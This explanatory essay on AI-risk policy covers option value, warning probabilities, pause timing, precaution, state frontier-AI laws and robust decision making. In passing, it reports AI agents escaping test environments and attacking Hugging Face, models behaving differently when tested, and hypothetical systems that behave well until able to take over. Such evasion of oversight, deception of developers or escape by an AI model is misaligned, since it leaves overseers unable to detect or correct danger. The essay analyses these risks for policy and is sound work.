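A power company that fits equipment to clean its chimney smoke can't get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes the tension this creates for a society that expects to learn more. The society might emit less pollution now in case the damage is permanent, or invest less in pollution control in case the equipment is wasted.

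Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains how ignoring these two kinds of irreversibility distorts an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Ignoring that a policy's costs are unrecoverable makes acting now look too good, while ignoring that the damage is permanent makes it look too bad. Which error is larger depends on the case. Pindyck reports that in an earlier model of Kolstad's, faster learning was a reason to pollute less at first if the policy had no unrecoverable costs, but could be a reason to pollute either more or less if it did.

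In Pindyck's own basic model, a pollutant builds up, and the damage that each unit does drifts up and down unpredictably. A government can pay a one-off, unrecoverable cost to end all emissions. An ordinary comparison would tell it to pay as soon as the expected damage it prevents is worth the cost. Pindyck shows that it should hold out for more than that, and multiplies the threshold by

γ ÷ (γ − 1)

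where γ is a number above 1 that gets smaller as the damage becomes less predictable. For example, if the damage has no overall trend, future money is discounted at 4% a year and the damage typically changes by about 20% a year, γ is 2. The government should then wait until the damage is twice as high as the ordinary threshold. If the damage changes by about 40% a year, it should wait until the damage is nearly four times as high.

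The model doesn't fit loss of control well, so it isn't a strong argument for patience about AI. In the model, damage changes gradually and visibly, so a government that waits can still adopt the policy later and suffers only the pollution that builds up in the meantime.

Pindyck's point about unrecoverable costs applies to AI risk. A company can restart a training run after a pause, but a research team that broke up may never re-form. A law with an end date is easier to undo than an agency with a staff, a budget and supporters.

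### When waiting wins

For example, suppose acting now costs c = 20 and prevents a loss of L = 1,000 that would otherwise occur with probability p = 5%. Let q be the chance of a warning in time, meaning evidence that is strong enough to prompt action and arrives while action can still prevent the harm.

If the government acts, it pays 20 whether or not the danger is real. If it waits, it pays nothing in the 95% of cases where the danger isn't real. In the other 5%, it either gets a warning and pays 20, or gets none and loses 1,000. On average, waiting costs

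p[qc + (1 − q)L] = 0.05 × [20q + 1,000(1 − q)] = 50 − 49q

With no chance of a warning, that is 50, so acting is much better. With a certain warning it is 1, so waiting is much better. The two are equal when q is 30/49, or about 0.61. In general, waiting wins if

q > (L − c/p) ÷ (L − c)

If p is 1%, waiting is better even when q = 0, because the average loss from waiting is 10, compared with 20 from acting. If p is 10%, waiting is better only when q is above 0.82.

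The same formula also gives the flip probability for any q. It is 2% if there will be no warning, 3.9% if there is a 50% chance of one, and 17% if the chance is 90%. So a minister who puts the danger at 10% but is confident a warning will come can reasonably wait, while one who puts it at 3% but doubts there will be a warning can reasonably act. They would probably argue about the probability of catastrophe, on which forecasters can't agree, even though they chose differently because they disagree about q.

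The example leaves out a lot, and some of the omissions change the answer:

| Change to the example | Waiting wins if q is above |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 0.61 |
| The measure prevents only half of the loss, early or late | 0.21 |
| The measure prevents all of the loss now, but only half after a warning | Waiting never wins |
| If the danger isn't real, there is a 20% chance of a false warning that makes the government act | 0.69 |
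| The measure has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 itself | 0.41 |
| The government can recover half the cost if the danger isn't real | 0.81 |

Many measures against AI risk probably work less well if they are adopted after a warning. For example, a shutdown procedure is easier to build into a data centre than to add during an emergency. If a measure would be too weak when adopted late, waiting for the warning isn't justified, even if the warning is guaranteed to come.

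The last row illustrates Pindyck's argument that a policy is worth adopting earlier if the government can abandon it at little cost. But the government recovers its money only if it learns that the danger isn't real, and with loss of control, it may never learn that for certain.

The example also allows only one decision. In practice, a minister who waits a year faces the same choice again, with a new p and a new q. The danger may look smaller by then, but there will be less time left for a warning to be useful.

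### How likely a warning is

For a warning to arrive in time, AI systems have to misbehave seriously while people can still stop them, somebody has to notice, the people in charge have to find the evidence convincing, and their response has to take effect before the danger does. Nobody has measured the probabilities of these four steps, but if they were 90%, 70%, 70% and 80%, each assuming the steps before it, q would be about 0.35. For q to reach 0.61, they would need to average about 88%.

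Most of the published argument is about the first step. Yudkowsky and Soares think no stage of testing on weak systems will give people what they need, because the methods must then work on the first try on a system that could defeat humanity.

Barnett and colleagues, who expect a gradual transition, imagine a genetic engineering programme to make people more intelligent. After many generations, the enhanced humans could easily defeat everyone else. But people would have more than one chance to make the programme safe, because they would see each generation grow up and could change course.

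Yudkowsky and Soares compare gradual AI progress to the growth of dragons. They argue that if you tried to enslave a brood of young dragons, it would hardly matter how quickly the dragons grew, because once mature "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether slow growth would make dragons safer, since dragons don't exist.

Both analogies assume part of their conclusion. Enhanced children would take about twenty years to grow up, among parents and teachers who understood them fairly well, whereas new AI models arrive every few months and researchers often can't explain what they do. The dragons are hostile from the start and good at hiding it, but the two sides disagree about whether AI would be like that.

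Yudkowsky and Soares are right that even if capability rises smoothly, there will be a first system that could defeat humanity, and nobody can test that system while it is too weak to do so. But the same is true of most engineering. The first 40-tonne lorry to cross a bridge is a new event, yet an engineer who has watched a 39-tonne lorry cross safely isn't very worried. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore also depends on the claim that the last system people tested is a poor guide to the next one.

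There is one good reason to think it might be. Unlike a lorry that has become heavy enough to break the bridge, an AI system that had behaved well only because it couldn't win would behave differently once it could. A gradual rise in capability can't show whether present systems are like this, but experiments on models that think they could escape might.

A gradual transition also helps only if people respond to what they see. A warning has to convince at least the people who can act on it. Informed people still disagree about what the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents was a warning of.

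### Preparing for some risks and deferring others

A developer can prepare for some risks now and wait on others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, sorts risks this way. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.

For most harms, they favour an approach they call "observe and mitigate", in which developers release a system in stages, watch for problems and tighten the safeguards that turn out to matter. They warn that premature rules often backfire, and note that airline deregulation benefited the economy without making flying less safe.

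They reject this approach for risks that could significantly harm humanity. Scientists in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation because they couldn't safely test it.

But Shah and colleagues don't prepare for every severe risk now. They concentrate on those that could arise from capabilities they can already foresee, up to AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. That includes systems that act on their own, systems with concepts that people find hard to understand, and systems that do AI research in roughly the way human researchers do. They defer some others:

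- AI whose goals drift as it learns new concepts while working.
- AI that improves itself by editing its own weights.
- Whatever new abilities a superintelligence might have.

Their reason for waiting is close to option value. Later evidence may show that a worry was unfounded, and safeguards are much easier to design once people know how a capability will arise. The plan also depends on seeing a deferred risk coming, so they assume "approximate continuity", which means that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly with increases in inputs, mainly computing power, data and research effort.

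They can tolerate sudden improvements that are rare, confined to a narrow skill, and not so large that a model goes from hopeless to reliable in one jump. They cite a historical search that found several technological leaps worth more than a century of earlier progress, but concluded that such leaps are uncommon. In AI, they say, performance on a narrow task almost never rises from chance to above 90% with a single increase in scale.

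Several things could break the assumption or make it less useful. A new way of building AI might replace the present one, and they say they would then have to rethink the whole approach. Dangerous abilities might come from combining many components that are each easy to copy, so guarding one model would achieve little. AI might also speed up capabilities research much more than safety research.

Shah and colleagues also stress that continuity has to be measured against inputs, not calendar time. Suppose a dangerous ability arrives two doublings of the inputs after the first clear sign of it. If the inputs double every six months, people have a year to respond. If automated research makes everything ten times faster, they have about five weeks, even though progress is just as smooth relative to inputs. Shah and colleagues would respond by using AI to speed up safety research as well. That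 might work inside a company, but a parliament can't speed up in the same way. For the same smooth progress, q could therefore be fairly high for a developer and very low for a government.

A gradual rise in ability can have a sudden effect. A system may get a little better each month at finding security flaws and then, one day, become good enough to escape the computer it runs on.

Reasons for deferring a risk can also go out of date quickly. Shah and colleagues set goal drift aside partly because AI seemed poor at learning new concepts on the fly, citing ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. But OpenAI's o3 had made its breakthrough on ARC-AGI a few months before their paper came out. That doesn't show that goal drift is near, and they do recommend continuing to monitor AI's ability to learn new concepts. Deferring a risk, unlike ignoring it, requires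 someone to decide what to monitor and what result would end the delay.

### When a later pause works better

Safety researchers may achieve more once they have stronger models to study, which could be a reason to delay a pause in AI development even without any prospect of a warning. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to determine when delaying is worth the risk.

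In the model, an AI company divides a growing supply of computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable and doing safety research. There is some danger in running the current system, which builds up with time, and some in each step to a stronger one, which depends on how far the company advances. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

danger per month = (danger of running the system + danger of advancing) × e^(−S)

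Gan takes the starting numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. By these numbers, it takes 18 months at full speed to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost all mental work, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. To match the group's other judgments, Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger.

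For a pause after which the company carries on exactly as it would have done, the value of a short extra delay is

(safety knowledge gained per month × danger still ahead) − danger per month of standing still

At the start, the value of a pause is about 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. The 1.386 is the total danger over the whole period, which corresponds to the 75%. The value falls as the company advances, because the current system becomes more dangerous and there is less future danger for new knowledge to reduce. Under these assumptions, people should pause early, since a pause does more harm than good from about month 16.

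Two changes can favour a later pause. Safety research may become more productive as models improve, and lessons from early models may stop working on later ones. Gan compares 12-month pauses during which the company moves the computing power for capability research into safety:

| Productivity of safety research on the last model, relative to the first | Share of early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk left by pausing at once | Risk left by pausing at the best time |
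| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| The same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A later start makes a noticeable difference only when both changes apply, and then it lowers the risk by just three percentage points. Someone who wants to delay a pause because "we will know more later" has to show that the later research would be enough better to make up for all the risk of going without protection in the meantime.

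A government may also want to promise to limit both danger and delay. In Gan's main scenario, it promises that the combined monthly danger from the three leading companies will never exceed about 5%, and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival can't overtake. The final system starts out about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, that takes 17 of the 30 available months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the government can't keep both promises under any policy.

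Gan finds one policy that keeps them if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The company spends the first year entirely on safety, then repeats its normal development path while using the spare computing power for more safety research. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, but customers get no service for 30 months. Between 57% and 69%, Gan does not establish whether any policy would work.

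The limit on danger can rule out an early pause as well as a late one. With the assumptions in the last row of the table and a looser limit of 15% a month, the company can keep both promises with a 12-month pause only if it starts the pause between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, too much of the knowledge fades before the final models arrive, and if it starts later, it has already broken the limit.

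Slowing down can even raise the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, limits on computing power that stretch the 18 months to 30 add about five percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, because people spend longer living with dangerous systems. A one-year pause at the very start that produces no safety progress lowers the chance by about the same amount, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company later gets through the most dangerous levels faster. That result assumes that going faster doesn't make each step more dangerous, though many people worry that it would.

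These inputs are judgments, and the 75% is far above what most forecasters have said. Gan reruns the scenario with 25%, 10% and 5% and gets the same productivity requirements, but only because the limit on danger is lowered in proportion. The model also assumes that companies obey the rules and that someone can measure the monthly danger, which nobody currently knows how to do. It is most useful for showing what has to be true for a delay to help. Researchers could begin now to measure how productive safety research is and whether its results carry over to stronger AI models.

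### Precaution without probabilities

A minister may conclude that p, q and the productivity of safety research are all unknown, and look for a rule that doesn't depend on them. Precautionary principles are the best-known attempts at such a rule.

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, set out in the Rio Declaration of 1992, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This form doesn't specify which measures to take, or how likely the threat has to be.

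The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something risky. The UN's World Charter for Nature says that where people don't fully understand the possible harm, "the activities should not proceed". Applied to AI, this rule would probably forbid any system that might be capable of escaping, since nobody knows how to prove that such a system is safe.

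Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle "threatens to be paralyzing", because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. For example, a ban on advanced AI might delay a cure for a disease, and since nobody can prove that it wouldn't, the principle forbids the ban too. Its defenders could apply it only to the risks of new technologies and not to the risks of going without them, but they would then have to explain why a death for lack of a drug matters less than a death caused by a new machine.

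His alternative, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, applies only when people can't assign probabilities to a potential catastrophe. Regulators should then allow a large margin of safety and look for the cheapest way to achieve it, rather than weigh every cost against every benefit. This avoids paralysis as long as only one of the options, acting or waiting, could lead to catastrophe. If halting AI in careful countries might hand the lead to a reckless one, both options could, and regulators can no longer use the principle to choose between them.

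The emphasis on low cost is still useful. In the earlier example, with a loss of 1,000 and a probability of 5%, waiting to take a measure that costs 1 and prevents a tenth of the loss is better than taking it now only if q is above 0.81. Even if the probability is 2%, at which the measure costing 20 is barely worth taking, waiting to take the cheap one is better only if q is above about 0.5. Someone who has no idea how large q is therefore has a good reason to take cheap measures early, but much less reason to take expensive ones early.

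*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* uses the precautionary principle to argue that states have a legal duty to regulate AI. It cites treaties and court rulings that extended the principle from the environment to public health, and concludes that precaution is now a general principle of international law. It also argues from the right to life, which binds almost every state and requires them to take reasonable steps against serious threats to their people's lives, including threats from private companies. If the precautionary principle applies, a state can't use scientific disagreement about a threat as an excuse for failing to act.

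The article's parallel with the 1991 climate negotiations closely fits the evidence dilemma. Some governments wanted to wait for conclusive evidence that people were warming the planet. Vanuatu's ambassador answered, "The proof, we fear, will kill us," speaking for small islands that a rising sea could cover.

The legal argument is weaker than the moral one. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges that lawyers disagree about whether the principle requires states to act or merely allows them to. It also proposes that developers should have to prove their systems are safe, but in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof in that way.

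The article also disputes the legal scholar John McGinnis's view that AI's benefits are certain, its existential risk is speculative, and governments should postpone any regulation aimed at that risk until they know more. His position is reasonable if q is high. The article replies that people may have only one chance to get this right, which amounts to saying that q is low. So a lawyer who wants to avoid estimating probabilities still has to judge whether a warning will come in time.

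## Getting evidence sooner

A government that delays a decision for a year will know more at the end only if somebody has spent the year collecting evidence. Much of the evidence about AI first appears inside the companies that build it, and those companies often have little reason to share that evidence. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web assistant that occasionally threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, although other researchers could have learned from one.

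*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, quotes legal advice that gives companies a reason not to write dangers down. An engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault may mean to help the company, but an opposing lawyer can later show the email to a jury. Unless the law requires such records, a company that looks hard for problems takes a legal risk that a competitor avoids by looking less.

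### Rules that produce information

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules help produce the missing evidence.

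This argument depends on mistakes doing little harm. If a government uses the amount of computation in training to decide which models a rule covers, the threshold may catch a harmless model. Forbidding its release would deprive people of a useful product, while requiring the developer to register it would only waste the time spent filling in a form. But a process requirement can also delay release. If a developer has to wait six months for an outside risk assessment before releasing a model, the requirement works much like a temporary ban.

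Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation, none of which requires a government to decide first which risks are real:

- **An institution:** a government institute that studies risks, evaluates systems and recommends good practice.
- **Nine kinds of record:** registration of frontier models (the most advanced ones), their intended behaviour, internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security, computing power and shutdown procedures.
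- **Two ways to make the records matter:** giving the public redacted versions and the authorities full ones, and letting courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors.
- **Three other measures:** labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting.

They compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US against this list in February 2025. The EU had gone furthest, with rules that at least partly met 14 of the 15 goals. The UK and the US each had a government institute and almost nothing else in force. None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments, and none let courts compare developers' records. The comparison is now nearly two years old and leaves out American state laws, which have since changed US regulation. It also counts only rules on paper, so it doesn't measure how much anyone has learned from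 them.

### Where sceptics and worriers agree

Casper and colleagues were partly answering a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, including Arvind Narayanan, who wanted a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. The article set out four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks and a blueprint of possible responses. Casper and colleagues found the milestones easy to agree with but too vague to act on.

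Many of the seventeen have since made more specific proposals that are consistent with the 15 goals. They want governments to encourage testing before release and to make large AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to officials. They also want better reporting of harm after release and legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose a similar list, starting from the view that AI is a normal technology that people will adopt gradually and keep under control. In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend "evidence-seeking policies". They say incident reporting, whistleblower protection, legal protection for researchers and early warning systems would help whatever happens with AI. They would also judge every AI policy partly by its effect on evidence. For example, releasing a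 model's weights makes it easier for outsiders to study the model but harder for the company to see how people use it.

Sceptics should want evidence about AI risk as much as people who fear it do. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might be able to show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements later settled the question.

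The comparison with asteroids is a little too encouraging, because observing an asteroid doesn't change its course, whereas AI models often recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will ever fully resolve the two camps' differences. But people who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree to set up ways of detecting it early.

### What three American states require

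In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from the most powerful models, partly over a lack of evidence. He said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and then convened a group of experts. This led to SB 53, a law for collecting such evidence, which the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes as an attempt to enact the group's recommendations.

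New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, as MeriTalk reported.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They put the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. They must also send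 the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having reason to believe it occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe it occurred |
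| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| First annual state report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

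These fines are small, since a million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the main penalties don't apply to them.

New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence, since the statement mostly covers ownership and contact details and the penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day.

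The definition of a "critical safety incident" is a more serious weakness for anyone hoping for an early warning. All three states use the same four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
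- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last category lets officials hear about a problem before it has hurt anyone. Even so, a developer might not have to report an event like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which a UN panel treated as a serious warning. Unless the attack injured someone or did enormous damage, it would have to qualify as deception, and a company could argue that its agents had broken out of a test environment without deceiving anybody.

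### What each instrument could show, and when

Incident reports can reduce uncertainty about how often AI systems already escape their developers' control. Officials should hear about an incident within days, but only if the developer has noticed it. A shorter deadline doesn't help with incidents the developer hasn't noticed. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, the company says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were getting out of their test environment. California also lets members of the public report incidents, through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so a victim could report an incident before the developer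 does.

The public will learn less than officials because the states publish only anonymised totals. The first are due from California in January 2027. These totals will be hard to interpret without figures for how much people use the systems. If reports double while use grows tenfold, for example, the systems may be getting safer. But even patchy official figures could improve on the AI Incident Database, whose entries come from news stories and so depend on what journalists find interesting.

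The audits in Illinois address a different uncertainty, whether developers do what they have promised. From 2028, an outside auditor will check each year whether a large developer has published a framework, followed it and made the required disclosures. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. An auditor could also find that a company had fully followed a weak framework, which would be little evidence that its models are safe.

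Audits also come late, starting about 18 months after the governor signed the law. If the trend in task length continues, leading systems will by then handle tasks 6 to 23 times as long as they did at the signing. Outside testing of models could provide evidence about dangerous capabilities much sooner, in the weeks before a release. None of the three laws requires such testing, though developers have to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. To judge a test result, readers also need to know how long the testers had, what access they got, who paid them and whether they were free to publish bad news.

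Whistleblowers can reveal at any time whether a company is hiding a danger it knows about. California's law forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" or that it has violated the act. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York considered whistleblower protection and audits but left them out of its final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations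 (RAISE Act)*.

Legal protection for researchers would help show how well the safeguards on released models work. To find out whether a model will help a criminal, a researcher often has to trick it into breaking its rules. This usually violates the developer's terms of service, so the researcher risks losing access or being sued. In 2024 about 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbour" for good-faith testing, similar to one in American cybersecurity law. The three state laws don't provide this protection. It could produce results within weeks of a model's release, but not for models that a company keeps to itself.

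Governments can also pay for experiments, which are the best way to learn why models misbehave and whether safety methods still work on stronger models. Vaid's study of cheating among agents is an example, and a similar study might take months. Experiments on whether results carry over to the next generation of models can't finish until that generation arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor want some of the money to go to neglected questions, such as how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. Early research on ozone and global warming is a good precedent. Scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and their predictions prompted people to look for it.

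Joint studies by opponents are more likely to clarify what the two sides disagree about than to discover new facts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's joint study, answering even a good question was expected to close little of the gap between the two groups. But a joint study can make later evidence more convincing. If a sceptic and a worrier agree in advance on an experiment and on what each result would mean, whoever the result goes against will find it harder to dismiss.

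### Costs and secrecy

The usual objection to such rules is that they burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules generally cost far less than substantive ones, and that the leading companies have already promised to do much of what the rules require. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch", and OpenAI has endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. This suggests the costs are manageable, but since companies seldom welcome rules that force them to reveal much, OpenAI's support may also be a sign that these rules require little disclosure.

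Some people also worry that reporting rules will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that it was needed, and that a democracy shouldn't choose to remain uninformed. This is mostly right, but the worry has some basis. An agency that collects reports also gains staff and an interest in expanding its work, and New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation. Some of those additions might be useful, such as a duty to report escapes that harm nobody.

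The more damaging objection is that developers control most of what they disclose. They write their own frameworks, do their own risk assessments and send summaries rather than full results. They can redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger security, and in Illinois the state receives the audit report redacted in this way. The laws forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Developers must also keep unredacted versions of what they publish for five years, but this would be more useful to a court after a disaster than to anyone trying to prevent one.

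A company can also resist when a state asks for more information. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations. A court hasn't yet ruled on that accusation. But a state with its own experts and access to unredacted records would depend less on a company's cooperation, which is a good argument for government institutes that can test models themselves.

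### When calls for more evidence are a way to delay

In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues quote him alongside similar statements about climate change in 1990 and AI in 2024, and invite readers to guess which is which. They argue that industries facing regulation have often paid for biased research and then pointed to the resulting doubt as a reason to wait. S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run such a campaign but later turned against it and wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

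Casper and colleagues see a possible parallel in AI. Seventeen researchers asked for a high standard of evidence in a 2024 article, which didn't disclose that five of them had ties to AI companies. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp.

The tobacco precedent is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence and who pays them, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Nobody can count permanent losses of control over AI the way doctors could already count smokers with lung cancer in 1965. Stricter standards of evidence would also have spared Americans a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. A fairer test of someone's sincerity is whether they support the means of getting the evidence they ask for. By that test, Narayanan and the other researchers who now recommend disclosure and monitoring look very different from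 the tobacco industry.

### If the danger gives no sign

All these instruments depend on visible signs of a problem. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over would produce no incidents to report and nothing for an employee to leak.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely because organisations trust machines with important decisions only after they have proved reliable at less important ones. In their example, someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it control of anything that mattered. They also regard deliberate deception as an engineering problem, since developers can test for it, examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it.

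The paperclip example works for a clumsy system but not for one that behaves well because it is being watched. It also depends on AI systems waiting for people to give them access, but OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's computers without anyone's permission. The reply about detection is stronger, though nobody knows whether detection will improve as fast as deception does.

A long clean record can also make people less careful. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Those warnings existed before the disaster, so better reporting might have helped.

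Evidence-seeking policies can make it more likely that somebody notices a problem and that the people in charge believe it. In the earlier example, raising both chances from 70% to 90% would raise q, the chance of a warning in time, from 0.35 to 0.58. But if the chance that a dangerous system misbehaves visibly in time is 30% rather than 90%, the same improvements would bring q to only about 0.19. Someone who expects danger to arrive abruptly should still support these policies, since they are cheap and that expectation may be wrong, but also needs protective measures that work without a warning.

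## Choosing measures that hold up across many futures

When people can't count on a warning and can't agree on the odds, they can still look for robust measures, which perform acceptably across many possible futures even if something else would do better in the one that seems most likely. Robust Decision Making is a well-known method for finding them. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed it around the turn of the millennium at RAND, an American research institute.

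The method came out of an argument over computer models of combat, which RAND was putting a lot of effort into in the early 1980s. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 and a British task force sailed to retake them, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict how the fighting would go. The modellers refused, saying their models were for insight rather than prediction. The sceptics wondered how useful insight could be if it came from a model nobody trusted to predict anything.

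Lempert and his colleagues think such a model can still be useful, because analysts can run it thousands of times on different assumptions to find what would make a plan fail. Robust Decision Making also starts with the options rather than the probabilities, in the hope that people who disagree about the future can still agree on what to do. Analysts usually ask people to agree on the probabilities first and then calculate the best option, so anyone who dislikes that option can attack the probabilities.

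### How the method works

An analysis has five steps, and analysts usually go through them several times:

1. The people with a stake in the decision list their goals, the measures they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, and the models that connect measures to results.
2. Analysts run each measure through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
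3. They search the results for the conditions in which a measure misses its goals.
4. They revise the measure to cope with those conditions, often by adding steps to take later if circumstances change, and test it again.
5. They show how the remaining measures compare, and leave the choice to the people responsible.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes an early example, in which Lempert and David Robalino compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of both. They tested the policies against 1,611 combinations of assumptions about the economy and the climate. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people wanted different things from the technology, and if either the technology improved with scale or people learned about it by adopting it. The result doesn't forecast whether these conditions will hold, but it gives people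 who disagree about that a specific question to argue about.

Searching for failures also reduces how much anyone has to predict. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) illustrates this with the reservoirs that supply Boston. A planner could start with the existing reservoirs and a goal of meeting demand with 95% reliability, then work out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would cause the reservoirs to miss that goal. Scientists would then have to judge only how likely those conditions are, instead of forecasting the local climate in detail before the planner could decide what to build.

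Instead of asking how likely an AI catastrophe is, a minister could similarly ask what would have to be true for incident reporting to be too little. But Helgeson points out that simple categories lose information. "Too dry" covers a slight shortage as well as a ruinous one. With AI, a single category could cover both an expensive accident and the permanent loss of human control, so the minister would need to separate them.

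### A water plan for Lima

Lima has nearly ten million people and gets about 6 millimetres of rain a year. Its water utility planned to build twelve large projects by 2040 for $2.3 billion, and was considering two more for $400 million. The projects included reservoirs, desalination plants and tunnels to bring water from other river basins.

The utility had assumed that demand would follow recent trends and that the climate would not change. Both assumptions were doubtful, because informal settlements on the outskirts were growing unpredictably, most of the glaciers that fed the main river had disappeared, and nobody knew whether rainfall in the mountains would rise or fall.

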